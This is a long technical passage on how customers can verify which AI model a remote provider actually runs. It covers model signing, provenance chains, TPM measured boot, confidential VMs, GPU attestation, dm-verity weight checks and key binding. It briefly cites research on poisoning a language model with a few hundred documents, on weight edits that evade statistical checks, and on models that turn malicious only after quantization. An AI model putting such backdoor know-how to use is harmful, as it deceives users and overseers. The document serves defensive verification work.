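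An outsider can sometimes guess the environment, so the result of 0 out of 198 is less bad than it sounds. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. Using only the details on the model's page, they reproduced one. When they added the publisher's rounding setting and precision for each tensor, they reproduced seven on an Intel-type processor and five on an Apple one. Switching off the combined operation produced matching files on both kinds of machine for the formats they compared most closely, with no measurable loss of quality. As of September 2026, llama.cpp, which most of these publishers use, did not yet switch it off by default.

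Fine-tuning is a form of training and has the same problems. Merging is usually simple arithmetic, so it should be easier to repeat if the person who did it publishes the recipe and names all the parent models.

### Proposals for linking a model to its parent

CoSAI's guidance sets out three levels of maturity. At the first, a publisher signs each model as a single object. At the second, called signature chaining, signed records connect a model to the models and other components it depends on. The third adds detailed records of how the model was developed, which an organisation can check automatically against its own rules. The guidance describes these levels in general terms and doesn't define a format for the records that link a model to its components. It is not a formal standard, though the coalition's board approved it in September 2025. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases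 Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced its release that November. The guidance's preference for OMS is unsurprising, since one of its editors, Mihai Maruseac of Google, also chairs the OpenSSF signing project.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) gives a more detailed proposal. It is an individual Internet-Draft, meaning that Sharif submitted it to the IETF, which has not endorsed it. The first version is dated 31 March 2026. Such drafts expire within six months unless someone updates them, and they are meant to be cited only as work in progress.

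Sharif proposes a chain of signed records in which each contains the hash of the one before:

- Training data: the root of a Merkle tree over every document in the training set.
- Weights: a hash of the weights, plus the hash of the training-data record.
- Quantization: the hashes of the original and quantized weights, the method, a hash of the tool, and the size of the rounding errors in each layer.

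Further records cover deployment and individual answers.

A developer links training data to weights by copying the hash of one record into another, which doesn't prove that the weights were trained on that data. The developer could list a carefully licensed set of documents and train on something else. Even an accurate list may not show whether the model has been compromised, because, as Sharif notes, researchers have found that about 250 poisoned documents can compromise a language model of any size.

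An outsider can test the quantization link by repeating the calculation, but they would need the calibration file and instructions for building an equivalent tool. The record includes neither, though it does identify the tool by its hash. Liu and Tsai propose that the quantizer sign a list of all the inputs, including the calibration file's hash and the build settings. Independent parties would then repeat the work and publish their results in a transparency log. SLSA provenance already has fields that could hold the information in this list, but doesn't require it.

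The error sizes in Sharif's record are meant to help detect tampering, since an unusually large error in one layer might indicate a malicious change, but small changes may go unnoticed. Liu and Tsai made small changes to the numbers that represent a single word in a quantized model, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The changes were all small enough to evade all three of their statistical tests, though an exact comparison of hashes would have caught them.

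The chain in the first version has no stage for fine-tuning or merging. Each record refers to only one predecessor, so recording a model merged from two parents would require a different structure.

Even a perfect link to the parent model can't show that the parent is safe. Researchers have prepared models that behave normally at full precision but maliciously once quantized. The quantization itself is done correctly in this attack, so repeating it produces the same malicious file.

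### Who signs models

NVIDIA says it has signed all of its own models in the NGC Catalog since March 2025, but its security documentation, which may be older, describes complete coverage as an eventual goal. According to IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models*, IBM signs every Granite 4.0 model it puts on Hugging Face. Red Hat distributes at least one Granite model as a signed container image. HiddenLayer reported that Google was prototyping OMS signing for Kaggle, its model repository.

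Registries that verify signatures are harder to find. NGC puts a "Signed" badge on a model's page and supplies the signature, but leaves the user to verify it. Sigstore proposed in 2025 that registries check each model on upload and show the result. None of the publishers above describes a registry that rejects a model with an invalid signature.

Probably only a very small share of models are signed, since Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models and only a few publishers are known to sign theirs. There seems to be no good figure for the share. One could start by counting the repositories that contain a `model.sig` file, but that count would miss signatures stored elsewhere and include invalid ones. As with provenance statements, a missing signature means little unless the publisher normally signs.

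### After the download

CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model is true only if users verify the signature, and only for the copy they verify. For example, NVIDIA's packaged inference servers, called NIM, download model files and check them against internal checksums. Under NVIDIA's instructions, the user verifies the signature by downloading the model again into a separate folder and running the check there. A successful check shows that the second copy is genuine, but it doesn't cover the files the server loads unless the user also compares the two copies.

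To reduce this gap, CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after download and again just before loading it. For the 140-gigabyte model, the second check would add about 70 seconds to each start. It would catch a damaged file, a shard left over from an earlier release, or a change by an intruder who had not also tampered with the checking program.

A signature check would not stop a dishonest provider, who controls the disk, the checking program and the message that reports the result. The provider could verify the genuine weights and then load others, or skip the check and send the customer the words "Verification succeeded". The publisher's signature doesn't help the customer here, because anyone can download it. Linux's dm-verity feature checks each block of a disk as a program reads it, but the provider decides whether to turn it on, and the customer can't see that setting from outside.

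## How does a machine prove to a distant party what software it started?

If the provider in the running example carried out every check described so far, the customer would still have to trust the provider's report of the results. With remote attestation, the report comes from a chip on the server, which records hashes of the software that the machine starts and signs them with a key that the operator isn't supposed to be able to extract.

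### Who does what

Birkholz and colleagues name the parties in *RFC 9334*, the IETF architecture known as RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS). In the running example they are:

- Attester: the provider's server, which produces the evidence.
- Verifier: a program or service that checks the evidence against a policy.
- Relying party: the customer, who uses the verifier's result to decide whether to send a prompt.
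- Endorser: the chip's manufacturer, which vouches for the chip's ability to measure software and sign the result.
- Reference value provider: whoever publishes the hashes that the right software should produce, such as the team that built the server's disk image.

One organisation can have several roles. If the provider also runs the verifier, the customer is back to taking the provider's word.

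### Background checks and passports

RATS describes two routes for the evidence. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the customer, who forwards it to a verifier and gets a result back, much as an employer asks a university about an applicant's degree. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier first, receives a signed result, and shows that result to each customer.

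Cohere, a company that sells language models, uses both for a service that runs models in confidential virtual machines. The customer installs a proxy, a Cohere program that refuses to send any data until attestation succeeds. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the route depends on the server's processor:

- On AMD processors, the proxy sends the server a nonce, receives the raw evidence and checks it on the customer's own machine. It asks an NVIDIA service to check the evidence about the GPU.
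- On Intel processors, the server sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, a verification service that Intel runs. Intel issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes, and the proxy checks the token.

A passport is simpler for the customer, because the proxy needs to recognise only one signer and one format. But the customer doesn't choose the nonce. If Intel stopped accepting a faulty firmware version one minute after issuing a token, the proxy could keep accepting that token until it expired. A background check avoids this delay, but it requires more code on the customer's side. It may also reveal server details that would help an attacker, such as an outdated firmware version.

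The two routes also require trust in different companies. On the AMD route, the customer runs the verifier, but Cohere wrote both the verifier and the software under test, and it publishes the reference values. On the Intel route, Intel makes the processor and runs the verifier. Intel offers evidence, signed by its own secure hardware, that its verification service ran unmodified code. This evidence would help against a rogue employee at the service, but not against a flaw in Intel's hardware.

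### Measured boot and the extend rule

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip found in most servers. It contains platform configuration registers (PCRs), which normally return to their starting values only when the machine restarts. Software can't write a chosen value into one of these registers. It can only extend the register:

```
new value = hash(old value, measurement)
```

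The TPM doesn't inspect software itself, so other components supply the measurements. In a measured boot, each program hashes the next one and extends a register with that hash before starting it. The firmware measures the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system), and the bootloader measures the kernel.

Suppose a toy hash multiplies the old value by 3, adds the measurement, squares the result and keeps the last three digits. The bootloader's measurement is 217, the original kernel's is 351 and the inference server's is 640. An intruder has replaced the kernel with one whose measurement is 352.

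```
                    intended kernel              altered kernel
start                                     000                          000
bootloader          217²  =     47,089 →  089    217²  =    47,089  →  089
kernel              618²  =    381,924 →  924    619²  =   383,161  →  161
inference server    3412² = 11,641,744 →  744    1123² = 1,261,129  →  129
```

The register already holds 161 when the altered kernel starts. The kernel can't set it back to 924. It can only look for a measurement that turns 161 into 924, then extend the register with 640 as usual. Finding one is easy with the toy hash, where 135 works because 3 × 161 + 135 = 618. A real hash such as SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen value.

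The altered kernel can still misreport whatever starts after it, for instance by extending the register with the right inference server's hash and then starting a different server. But the bootloader has already recorded the kernel's own hash, so a verifier checks the measurements in order and can't rely on anything after the first one it doesn't recognise. Nothing measures the first piece of firmware, so the verifier has to accept it as a root of trust.

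### The event log and the quote

A final value of 744 doesn't reveal which programs led to it, so the machine also keeps an event log that lists the measurements in order. An attestation then works like this:

1. The verifier sends a nonce.
2. The TPM signs the nonce together with a hash of the chosen registers. This signed message is a quote.
3. The machine sends the quote, the register values and the event log.
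4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then replays the log by applying the extend rule to each entry. The result must match the quote.
5. The verifier compares each entry with its reference values.

The log doesn't need its own signature. As *TPM2 Quote* explains, even the register values are sent unsigned, because the quote contains only their hash. If the operator changes 352 to 351 in the log, replaying it gives 744, which doesn't match the hash of 129 that the TPM signed. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, describe an IETF workflow for checking network equipment with TPMs.

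### Linux's list of file hashes

Measured boot normally stops once the kernel has started, but Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) continues measuring individual files. According to *IMA and EVM Concepts*, a guide to the feature, the kernel hashes each file covered by its policy when a program first opens it. The kernel then adds the hash to a list and extends a TPM register, usually PCR 10. The first entry in the list is a hash of PCRs 0 to 9, which links the list to the preceding boot.

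Like Python's RECORD, this list is unsigned. Suppose an intruder empties `blib2to3/__init__.py`, as in the earlier example, and restarts the program that uses it. Editing one line of RECORD was enough to hide the change. But with IMA, the kernel extends PCR 10 with the hash of the empty file before Python reads it. If the intruder then puts the old hash into the list, replaying the list no longer gives the PCR 10 value in the quote.

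The two lists also cover different files, since RECORD lists what somebody installed and IMA lists what programs opened, in any directory. In the earlier example, Python loaded an edited module from `/srv/app` instead of the clean one. IMA could reveal the edited copy, but RECORD would not.

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) records a file's hash only if its policy covers that kind of file. Python reads its modules as data, so under a policy that covers only executable programs, IMA would record the Python interpreter but none of the inference server's code. An entry in IMA's list also doesn't show which process is using the file. After an upgrade without a restart, the list may contain hashes from both releases, because the old process read one set of files and the installer read the other. Launch options aren't files, so the list doesn't show the option that makes a server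 round its weights. IMA can't detect changes to memory after the kernel has measured a file.

A machine that hasn't been tampered with can still look suspicious. If one program is writing to a file while another reads it, the kernel can't record a reliable hash, so it records a violation. Searching a system log that is still growing can cause one. Linux can also start a new kernel without restarting the hardware. The TPM registers then keep their old values, so the verifier needs the measurement lists from both kernels. If the old kernel measures files after copying its list for the new one, those entries are lost and the list may no longer match the quote.

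The list can also grow after the quote is signed and before the list is read. A verifier therefore replays entries until the calculated value matches the quote, as *IMA Event Log* describes. The Linux kernel documentation's *IMA Measurements Export and Delete* describes moving older entries into storage to save memory and sending the verifier only the new ones.

### Confidential virtual machines

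A TPM records what software a machine started but doesn't stop the operator from changing the machine's memory afterwards. This is a serious gap in cloud computing, because the operator controls the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines and can ordinarily read and alter their memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are processor technologies that encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys the hypervisor never has, and produce signed reports of what the virtual machine started with.

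Before the virtual machine runs its first instruction, the processor hashes the machine's initial memory, including its firmware. This hash is the launch measurement. The kernel usually loads later, so the measurement has to cover it indirectly. On AMD, the initial memory can include hashes of the kernel, its start-up files and its command line, which the firmware checks before starting the kernel. Intel provides four additional registers that software can extend like a TPM's. Cohere's AMD machines get similar registers from a virtual TPM, a software version of the chip.

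Tinfoil, a company that hosts open-weight models, uses the kernel's command line to make the launch measurement cover the inference server too. The command line contains the hash of a configuration file that specifies which container images to run. If the operator edits the file to run last year's inference server, the file no longer matches the hash, and the check at start-up fails. If the operator changes the hash as well, the launch measurement changes, and the customer's check fails. The weights load later and need a separate check.

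A simplified report might contain:

```
launch measurement    e41c...
debugging allowed     no
security versions     patch levels of the processor's firmware
report data           9a07...   chosen by the virtual machine
signature             from a key that belongs to this processor
```

A verifier needs to check the debugging field as well as the launch measurement, because a virtual machine with the right measurement can still let the host inspect its memory. The virtual machine can put any 64 bytes in the report data field, such as a hash of the customer's nonce and the public key that the customer will use to encrypt prompts.

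To check the signature on an AMD report, the verifier follows a chain of certificates from the processor's key to AMD's root certificate. Intel's process has an extra step, described in *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026). The virtual machine gets a report from Intel's TDX software and passes it to a separate protected program on the same server, which signs the report to produce a quote. The program's signing key is in turn signed by another key that Intel has certified.

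A valid chain shows that a genuine processor signed the report, provided nobody has extracted its key. It doesn't show who owns the processor, and anyone can buy one. Birkholz and colleagues note that a company that wants only its own laptops on its network needs to recognise individual devices as well as their manufacturer.

*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a system for running confidential workloads on servers that someone else operates. Its design doesn't rely on trusting the cloud company's hypervisor, but it does rely on trusting whoever houses the machine not to attack the hardware physically. The paper acknowledges that the cloud company usually houses the machine too. In the running example, this would be true of a provider that owns its servers, so the customer would have to trust the provider not to probe its own hardware.

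A new nonce makes only the signature current. The launch measurement still dates from when the virtual machine started, although Cohere says its attestation result reflects the environment's current state.

A matching measurement doesn't keep administrators out either. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read sensitive data there. The memory encryption still works as designed, but it doesn't stop the administrator, who comes in through a tool that is part of the measured software. Their system adds a kernel module that measures the application separately. The system releases decryption keys only to an application with the right hash, and it turns off features that would let an administrator copy the application's memory.

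### The GPU's own report

GPUs have their own memory and firmware, so they need their own protection. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have a confidential mode that protects data in the GPU and encrypts traffic between it and the virtual machine. The processor's launch measurement doesn't show whether this mode is on, so the GPU produces a separate report. Schambach and colleagues describe the process for Hopper:

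1. Software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce.
2. The GPU signs a report containing the nonce and its measurements, using a key that it created when it started.
3. The verifier checks that a permanent key inside the GPU has signed this start-up key, and that valid NVIDIA certificates cover the permanent key.
4. The report identifies the versions of the GPU's driver and firmware. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions and compares them with the measurements.

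The result shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is running known firmware in confidential mode. It doesn't identify the model or the inference server, because the GPU doesn't measure them.

A customer who receives valid processor and GPU reports still doesn't know whether they describe the same server. A provider could take the processor report from one machine and the GPU report from another, while an ordinary GPU answers the customer's prompts. Including the customer's nonce in both reports would show that they are recent, but the provider could pass the same nonce to two machines.

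One solution is to have the measured software check the GPU. Tinfoil's virtual machine checks each GPU as it starts and shuts down if a check fails. The customer then needs to verify only the processor's report, because the launch measurement covers the code that checks the GPUs.

Another method is to put the GPU evidence inside the processor's report. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network that rents computers from anonymous owners does this. Its authors work for Manifold Labs, which runs the network, and for Intel. Software in the virtual machine collects a signed report on all the attached GPUs and embeds it in the data field of the Intel quote. That field holds only 64 bytes, so the software presumably inserts a hash and sends the full report alongside. The network repeats the process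 about every 72 minutes with a new nonce.

In both designs, the link between the reports depends on the software in the virtual machine. If altered software accepted a GPU report from another server, the Intel quote would still have a valid signature. The customer would detect the alteration only by checking the launch measurement.

A server with eight GPUs is what Birkholz and colleagues call a composite device. Their example is a large router in which one main slot collects evidence from the other slots and sends it all to the verifier. In a GPU server, the virtual machine collects and sends the evidence. It has to report how many GPUs are attached and the state of each, because otherwise an operator could leave out a GPU that isn't in confidential mode. The GPUs exchange intermediate results while running a large model, so even one unprotected GPU could expose customers' data.

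### Where reference values come from

The launch measurement `e41c...` is useful only if the customer knows which software produces it. NVIDIA publishes the reference values for its GPUs. Whoever builds the virtual machine's disk image usually calculates the value for that machine. Tinfoil does this in a public GitHub workflow, which builds the image and publishes the expected measurement in a statement signed through Sigstore. Patidar and colleagues calculate the expected value for each virtual machine and store it with the key to that machine's encrypted disk. The machine receives the key only if its measurement matches, so the disk won't unlock if the owner alters the kernel.

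Even a one-line kernel fix gives a completely different measurement, as does an update to the virtual machine's firmware, which the cloud company may supply on its own schedule. If the provider takes a day to move 100 servers to a new image, a verifier that accepts only the new measurement will reject most of them at first. If the verifier keeps accepting the old measurement for months, the provider can return to a release with a known security hole and still pass.

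RATS therefore allows a policy to accept a set of values, which the verifier's owner can narrow once an update is complete. It also allows ranges, which suit the security version numbers in a report. For example, a policy can require version 8 or later without listing every version.

A match shows only that the machine started the same software that somebody used to calculate the reference value. To find out what that software is, the customer needs to connect the hash to source code that people can inspect.

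A reproducible image provides the strongest connection, because anyone can rebuild it and calculate the measurement. Cohere and Tinfoil both say their images are reproducible. Without a reproducible image, the customer has to rely on signed provenance, and therefore on the build platform. If an attack like the one on TanStack added malicious code during the build, the workflow would measure the compromised image and sign the result as usual. Every server running that image would then pass attestation.

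Accepting new releases automatically creates a similar problem. Tinfoil's router, which passes customers' requests to the model servers, looks up each model's latest release and accepts the measurement published with it. A malicious release could therefore start receiving prompts soon after publication. Tinfoil says its public log makes it impossible to change the code without also changing the expected measurements, but the log would only help somebody discover the malicious release. A customer could accept only measurements that a reviewer had approved, but the service would stop working for them whenever the provider deployed an update that the reviewer hadn't yet approved.

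### What confidential computing costs

Running a model in confidential mode takes extra time, mostly because communication with and between the GPUs is encrypted. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a server with confidential mode on and off. The server had Intel processors with TDX and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The inference tests below used SGLang, open-source software for serving models.

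| Workload | GPUs used | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang, 16 to 64 requests at once | 1 | 34% to 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (quantized), patched SGLang, up to 32 requests at once | 1 | under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 2,048-token answers, 32 requests at once | 4 | about 1.5% |
| The same model and load | 8 | about 3% |
| The same model with 256-token answers | 8 | about 14% |
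| Training models of 41 and 43 billion parameters | 8 | 10% to 13% |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which builds a confidential computing platform, so they have an interest in showing that the overhead can be low. Their headline figure of 1% to 3% applies to well-configured inference. The second row is closest to the running example, although the model in that row was quantized and the provider in the example has promised 16-bit weights.

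Much of the avoidable slowdown comes from sending the GPU many small pieces of work. Sending one took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a test of a 9-billion-parameter model on vLLM, another inference server, each step required sending about 185 pieces. The extra 12 or so microseconds for each piece added 2.2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Output fell by a third, from 1,772 tokens per second to 1,179.

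An inference server can avoid most of this by recording the pieces of work once and sending them together. In an artificial test, confidential mode made a step 1.04 times as long when the entire step was sent as one bundle, and 2.41 times as long without bundling. The large loss in the table's first row had another cause. SGLang normally copies each finished token back from the GPU while the GPU works on the next one, but confidential mode made the GPU wait for each copy until a software patch restored the overlap.

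Encrypting the links between GPUs causes a slowdown that patches can't remove. In most tests, transfers between GPUs lost 10% to 18% of their speed. The loss was greatest when the answers were short, because processing the prompt requires a lot of this traffic.

Schambach and colleagues tested one H200, a GPU from the older Hopper generation, with TDX and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With prompts and answers of 128 tokens each, the time between tokens was 73.9% longer for a batch of one request and 35.2% longer for a batch of 64. The delay before the first token rose by 38.3% for 32-token prompts and 11.2% for 1,024-token prompts.

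These results are much worse than the best Blackwell figures, but Blackwell's hardware may not be the reason for the gap. The 35% slowdown is close to what Asad and Grunseid found for a model of similar size on a Blackwell GPU with unpatched software. The two studies also used different inference servers and workloads.

Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode slowed copying data to a GPU from 51.6 gigabytes per second to between 3.5 and 10, depending on the test. At those speeds, copying the 140-gigabyte model into GPU memory would take between 14 and 40 seconds instead of about 3. This delay would occur each time the provider loaded the model, but not for each request. They didn't measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes.

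## How are the model weights and a user's request tied to that proof?

A launch measurement doesn't normally cover the provider's 140 gigabytes of weights, because the inference server reads them from disk after the machine has started. A customer could therefore receive a valid report on the right software while that software loads a different model. The customer also needs a way to know that their prompt went to the machine the report describes.

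It is enough for the processor to measure the expected hash of the weights and a program that rejects any data not matching it, rather than the weights themselves. *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026) describes a tool called Modelwrap that does this. Tinfoil sells the service, and the performance figures below are its own, but Modelwrap is open source, so anyone can repeat the packaging.

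### From a commit to a launch measurement

Modelwrap prepares a model in three steps:

1. It downloads the files from Hugging Face at a named commit and checks them against Hugging Face's checksums.
2. It arranges the folders in a standard way and packs the files into a read-only disk image, so that anyone who repeats the process gets the same bytes.
3. It builds a Merkle tree over the image and outputs the root hash.

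Tinfoil's post describes putting the root hash on the kernel's command line. In Tinfoil's documentation, the root hash goes into the configuration file that lists the container images, and the command line contains that file's hash:

```
weights and settings in the disk image
  → root hash
    → configuration file that lists the root hash
      → hash of that file, on the kernel's command line
        → launch measurement
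          → report signed by the processor
```

If the provider packages an 8-bit version of the model, the root hash changes, and so does everything computed from it, including the launch measurement. The customer's check of that measurement then fails. If the provider instead keeps the promised root hash but attaches a disk with different weights, the measurement is correct, but the machine rejects the disk.

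The Linux feature dm-verity enforces this. Whenever the inference server reads a block, dm-verity hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root. If a hash doesn't match, the server gets an error instead of the data. The inference server needs no changes, so Tinfoil can run standard releases.

The provider can't secretly turn dm-verity off, as it could on an ordinary server, because that would change the report. dm-verity also stops the intruder in the earlier example, who swapped the weights after a script had checked them, because it checks the same bytes that it passes to the inference server.

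### Checking 34 million blocks

The tree is wider than the two-way tree in the first section. A block is 4,096 bytes and a hash is 32 bytes, so one block can hold 128 hashes. For the 140-gigabyte model, that gives:

```
                          blocks
weights               34,179,688
hashes, level 1          267,029
hashes, level 2            2,087
hashes, level 3               17
hashes, level 4                1
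```

The root hash is the hash of the single block at level 4. The four levels of hashes take up 269,134 blocks, or about 1.1 gigabytes. This is 0.8% of the size of the model, the same overhead that Tinfoil measured. To check one block of weights from scratch, the kernel hashes that block and one block at each level, for a total of five hash calculations. With a two-way tree, it would need up to 27 calculations but would read fewer bytes.

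Tinfoil packaged a 549-megabyte model in 5 seconds, a 183-gigabyte model in about 4 minutes, and the 554-gigabyte Kimi K2 in 13 minutes 25 seconds. At those rates, the 140-gigabyte model would take a little over three minutes to package, and each version would need packaging only once.

Dm-verity also slows loading. Reading a model from a fast disk, with nothing cached, took about 80% longer. If the 140-gigabyte model normally loaded in 70 seconds, it would take about 126. Tinfoil planned to move to Linux 6.19, which it said improves these reads by roughly 35%.

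Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity adds no delay but no longer checks them, so it couldn't detect a flipped bit like those in the Rowhammer attacks.

### What a matching root hash leaves open

The customer has to know the right root hash. They can calculate it by running Modelwrap on the promised commit, but that means downloading the whole model, so most customers would probably take the value from somebody else.

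They also rely on the measured software to use the verified disk. An inference server could mount the right disk image, ignore it, and fetch other weights over the network, so someone trustworthy must have read the code from which the expected measurement was computed.

The root hash covers everything in the model's folder, so adding a chat template there would change the hash. It doesn't cover the launch option that rounds 16-bit weights to 8 bits. According to Tinfoil, the containers start with the settings in the measured configuration file, so an option set there would change the launch measurement. A customer who compared only the root hash would miss the rounding option, so they need to read the configuration file or trust somebody who has.

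Tinfoil considered two simpler designs. Putting the weights inside the virtual machine's image would also work, but every model would need a separate image. Checking a publisher's signature would not stop the host from altering the disk afterward.

### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Suppose the provider has two servers. Server A is a confidential virtual machine that runs the promised 16-bit model. Server B is an ordinary machine that runs an 8-bit version. The customer sends a nonce, and the provider passes it to A and returns A's report. The provider then sends the customer's prompt to B.

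The report is genuine and fresh, and its measurements are correct. The nonce doesn't help, because A did answer the customer's challenge. An ordinary web certificate doesn't help either, since it proves only that the connection ends at a machine the provider controls, and the provider controls both machines.

The solution is to put a key in the report. When A starts, it creates a pair of keys and keeps the private key in its encrypted memory. It then asks the processor for a report whose data field contains a hash of the public key. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes a research prototype for running language models confidentially, hashes the key together with the verifier's nonce. The customer's software recalculates this hash from the key it receives:

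```
in A's report:                  hash(nonce, A's key)

provider sends A's key:         hash(nonce, A's key)    match
provider sends B's key:         hash(nonce, B's key)    no match, so stop
```

If the keys match, the customer encrypts the prompt so that only A can decrypt it, even if the provider delivers it to B. The same check stops an outsider who intercepts the connection and substitutes their own key. It doesn't stop A's own software from decrypting the prompt and forwarding it to B, so the customer still depends on what the measured code does.

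Tinfoil uses this method with the keys that protect ordinary web connections. Code running in a browser can't inspect those keys, so Tinfoil can instead encrypt the body of each request to another key that the report covers. The headers stay readable so that intermediate servers can route the request.

### Reusing a report

Producing a report takes much longer than checking one. In the *OpenPcc* prototype, producing a combined report for the processor and GPU took about 2 seconds, while the customer's checks took 1.5 milliseconds. The prototype therefore reuses each report for a few minutes. If 100 requests share one report, the overhead averages about 22 milliseconds per request.

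NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically happening once, at startup. Most prompts are then sent without a new report, and the customer relies on the private key still being inside the virtual machine that an earlier report described. In *OpenPcc*, a node creates a new key whenever it restarts, so a provider who restarted it with other software couldn't decrypt prompts encrypted for the old key.

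### Several servers behind one address

A large service can't give each customer a single machine, so Tinfoil runs its router in a confidential virtual machine too. The customer's software verifies the router, and the router verifies each model server before sending it any prompts.

Tinfoil's router program has a list compiled into it that links each model's name to a code repository. If the company changed the list to send one model's requests to another, the router's measurement would change. Tinfoil's ordinary servers supply only the addresses of available machines. This design addresses the problem in the first section's example, where a load balancer could send a prompt to a machine nobody had checked.

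The customer trusts the router's code to do the checking. They can query the router for the release and measurement it accepts for each model, and each response names the server that produced it. The customer may not be able to check that server directly, because it restricts incoming connections.

A company that resells access to a model can break this chain if it decrypts prompts before passing them on, because the customer's encrypted connection then ends at the reseller. The reseller may have verified the model server, but the customer has to trust its claim to have done so.

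### Status pages and receipts

Cohere's web app shows a green shield beside each model that links to a page of details about the hardware, firmware and software. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* calls this page informational and says that nothing on it is bound to the customer's actual connection. In the two-server example, the provider could display A's correct report while B answered every prompt. A badge, screenshot or PDF has the same weakness because it isn't bound to the connection either.

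Cohere tells customers to rely on its proxy instead, which also checks that the encryption key belongs to the attested machine.

A successful check convinces only the customer who made it. To show an auditor next month which model produced an answer, the customer needs a signed record of the answer. Cohere provides each response with a certificate that the customer's application can verify. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a common format for a signed receipt containing the model's identity, hashes of the input and output, and details of the attestation. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft that expires on 6 January 2027. In the draft on model lineage discussed earlier, Sharif claims that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a specific model version and its training data.

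### Which services are live

Most confidential AI services exist to keep prompts private, and it doesn't follow that they let customers check which model is running.

| Service or design | Status | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | Live | Software, configuration and open weights |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Live | Firmware, operating system, container rules and GPU firmware |
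| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Live | Published server images, but only part of the source code |
| Google Private AI Compute | Live | Attestation, but no published programs or source code |
| Azure AI Confidential Inferencing | Offered in 2025 | A policy that names the approved model, runtime and system prompt |
| OpenAI Private Inference | Closed test | No public details about checking the model |
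| *OpenPcc* | Research prototype | Software that others can rebuild |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | Paper only | Source code of the program that loads the model |

Cohere's list of measured components has no separate entry for the weights. They may be inside one of the measured images, but a customer can't tell from the list.

The entries for Apple and Google come from the survey in *OpenPcc*. Apple publishes its server software images in a transparency log, but outsiders can't rebuild them from source. Apple also both makes and certifies the hardware, so a customer who distrusts Apple has nobody else to rely on. The grades in the survey's comparison table are only a rough guide. The table marks Google as separating those two roles, although the survey's text criticizes Google for combining them. It also doesn't mark Anthropic's design as having remote attestation, although the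 design depends on it.

Meta runs a similar service, called Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp.

The description of Microsoft's policy comes from *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026), which cites a 2024 Microsoft article. If that description is accurate and still current, a customer could check the system prompt as well as the model, which is more of the configuration than most services cover.

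*OpenPcc* claims its measurements cover the firmware, kernel and application. But it names only one measurement of the server's software among the prototype's checks, Intel's MRTD value, which covers the firmware. A customer who checked that value alone couldn't tell which inference server or model was running.

OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of companies in November 2026. The Russian news report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) says the service protects companies' data while a model processes it and OpenAI has not announced a date for a wider launch. The report doesn't mention any way for a customer to check which model answers.

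As of late November 2026, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appears to offer customers or outside evaluators attested proof of which model handles their requests. An evaluator who tests a model through one of these companies' ordinary services has to take the company's word that the public gets the same model.

### Closed weights

A customer can't calculate the expected root hash of a model whose weights are secret. Tinfoil lets the owner of private weights build the disk image themselves, and the root hash still appears in the report. If the hash is the same in June and December, the weights haven't changed. This would help customers who suspect that a developer has quietly replaced a model.

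A constant hash doesn't show which model it belongs to. If a developer packaged a small, cheap model as its flagship on the first day, the hash would stay the same and every later check would pass. A changed hash can also mislead, because splitting the same weights into different files would produce a new hash without changing the model's behaviour.

Customers learn more from the hash if somebody they trust has linked it to evidence about the model. For example, an evaluator could test a model on an attested machine and publish the results with the model's root hash. Customers could then check that the model answering their prompts had the same hash, without seeing the weights.

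Bicakci proposes something similar for a public agency that uses a secret model to help score grant applications. Before scoring begins, the agency signs a list of hashes for the approved model, scoring rules and prompt template, and publishes the list in a transparency log. Each score comes with a signed bundle of hashes that covers the original application, the text the model received, the approved configuration and the output. An appeals board could confirm that the agency had used the approved model on the right application.

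This is a design, not a working system. Bicakci points out that an agency has a conflict of interest if it maintains its own list of approved hashes, and would prefer an independent body to do it. The bundle wouldn't show that the approved model was fair or accurate.

### Proving the machine to the model's owner

Developers of closed models have a problem of their own, which is how to run their weights on somebody else's machine without letting that company copy them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a solution:

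1. A loader program starts inside a TEE and fetches the encrypted weights.
2. The loader sends a key server a signed report that contains a new public key.
3. The key server checks the report, encrypts the weights' decryption key with that public key, and sends it back.
4. The loader decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

This assures the developer that only an approved program can read the weights, but the customer still can't tell from it which weights the program received. The loader is deliberately generic, so the same program, with the same measurement, can run many different models. The loader could identify the model by hashing the decrypted weights and including the hash in its report.

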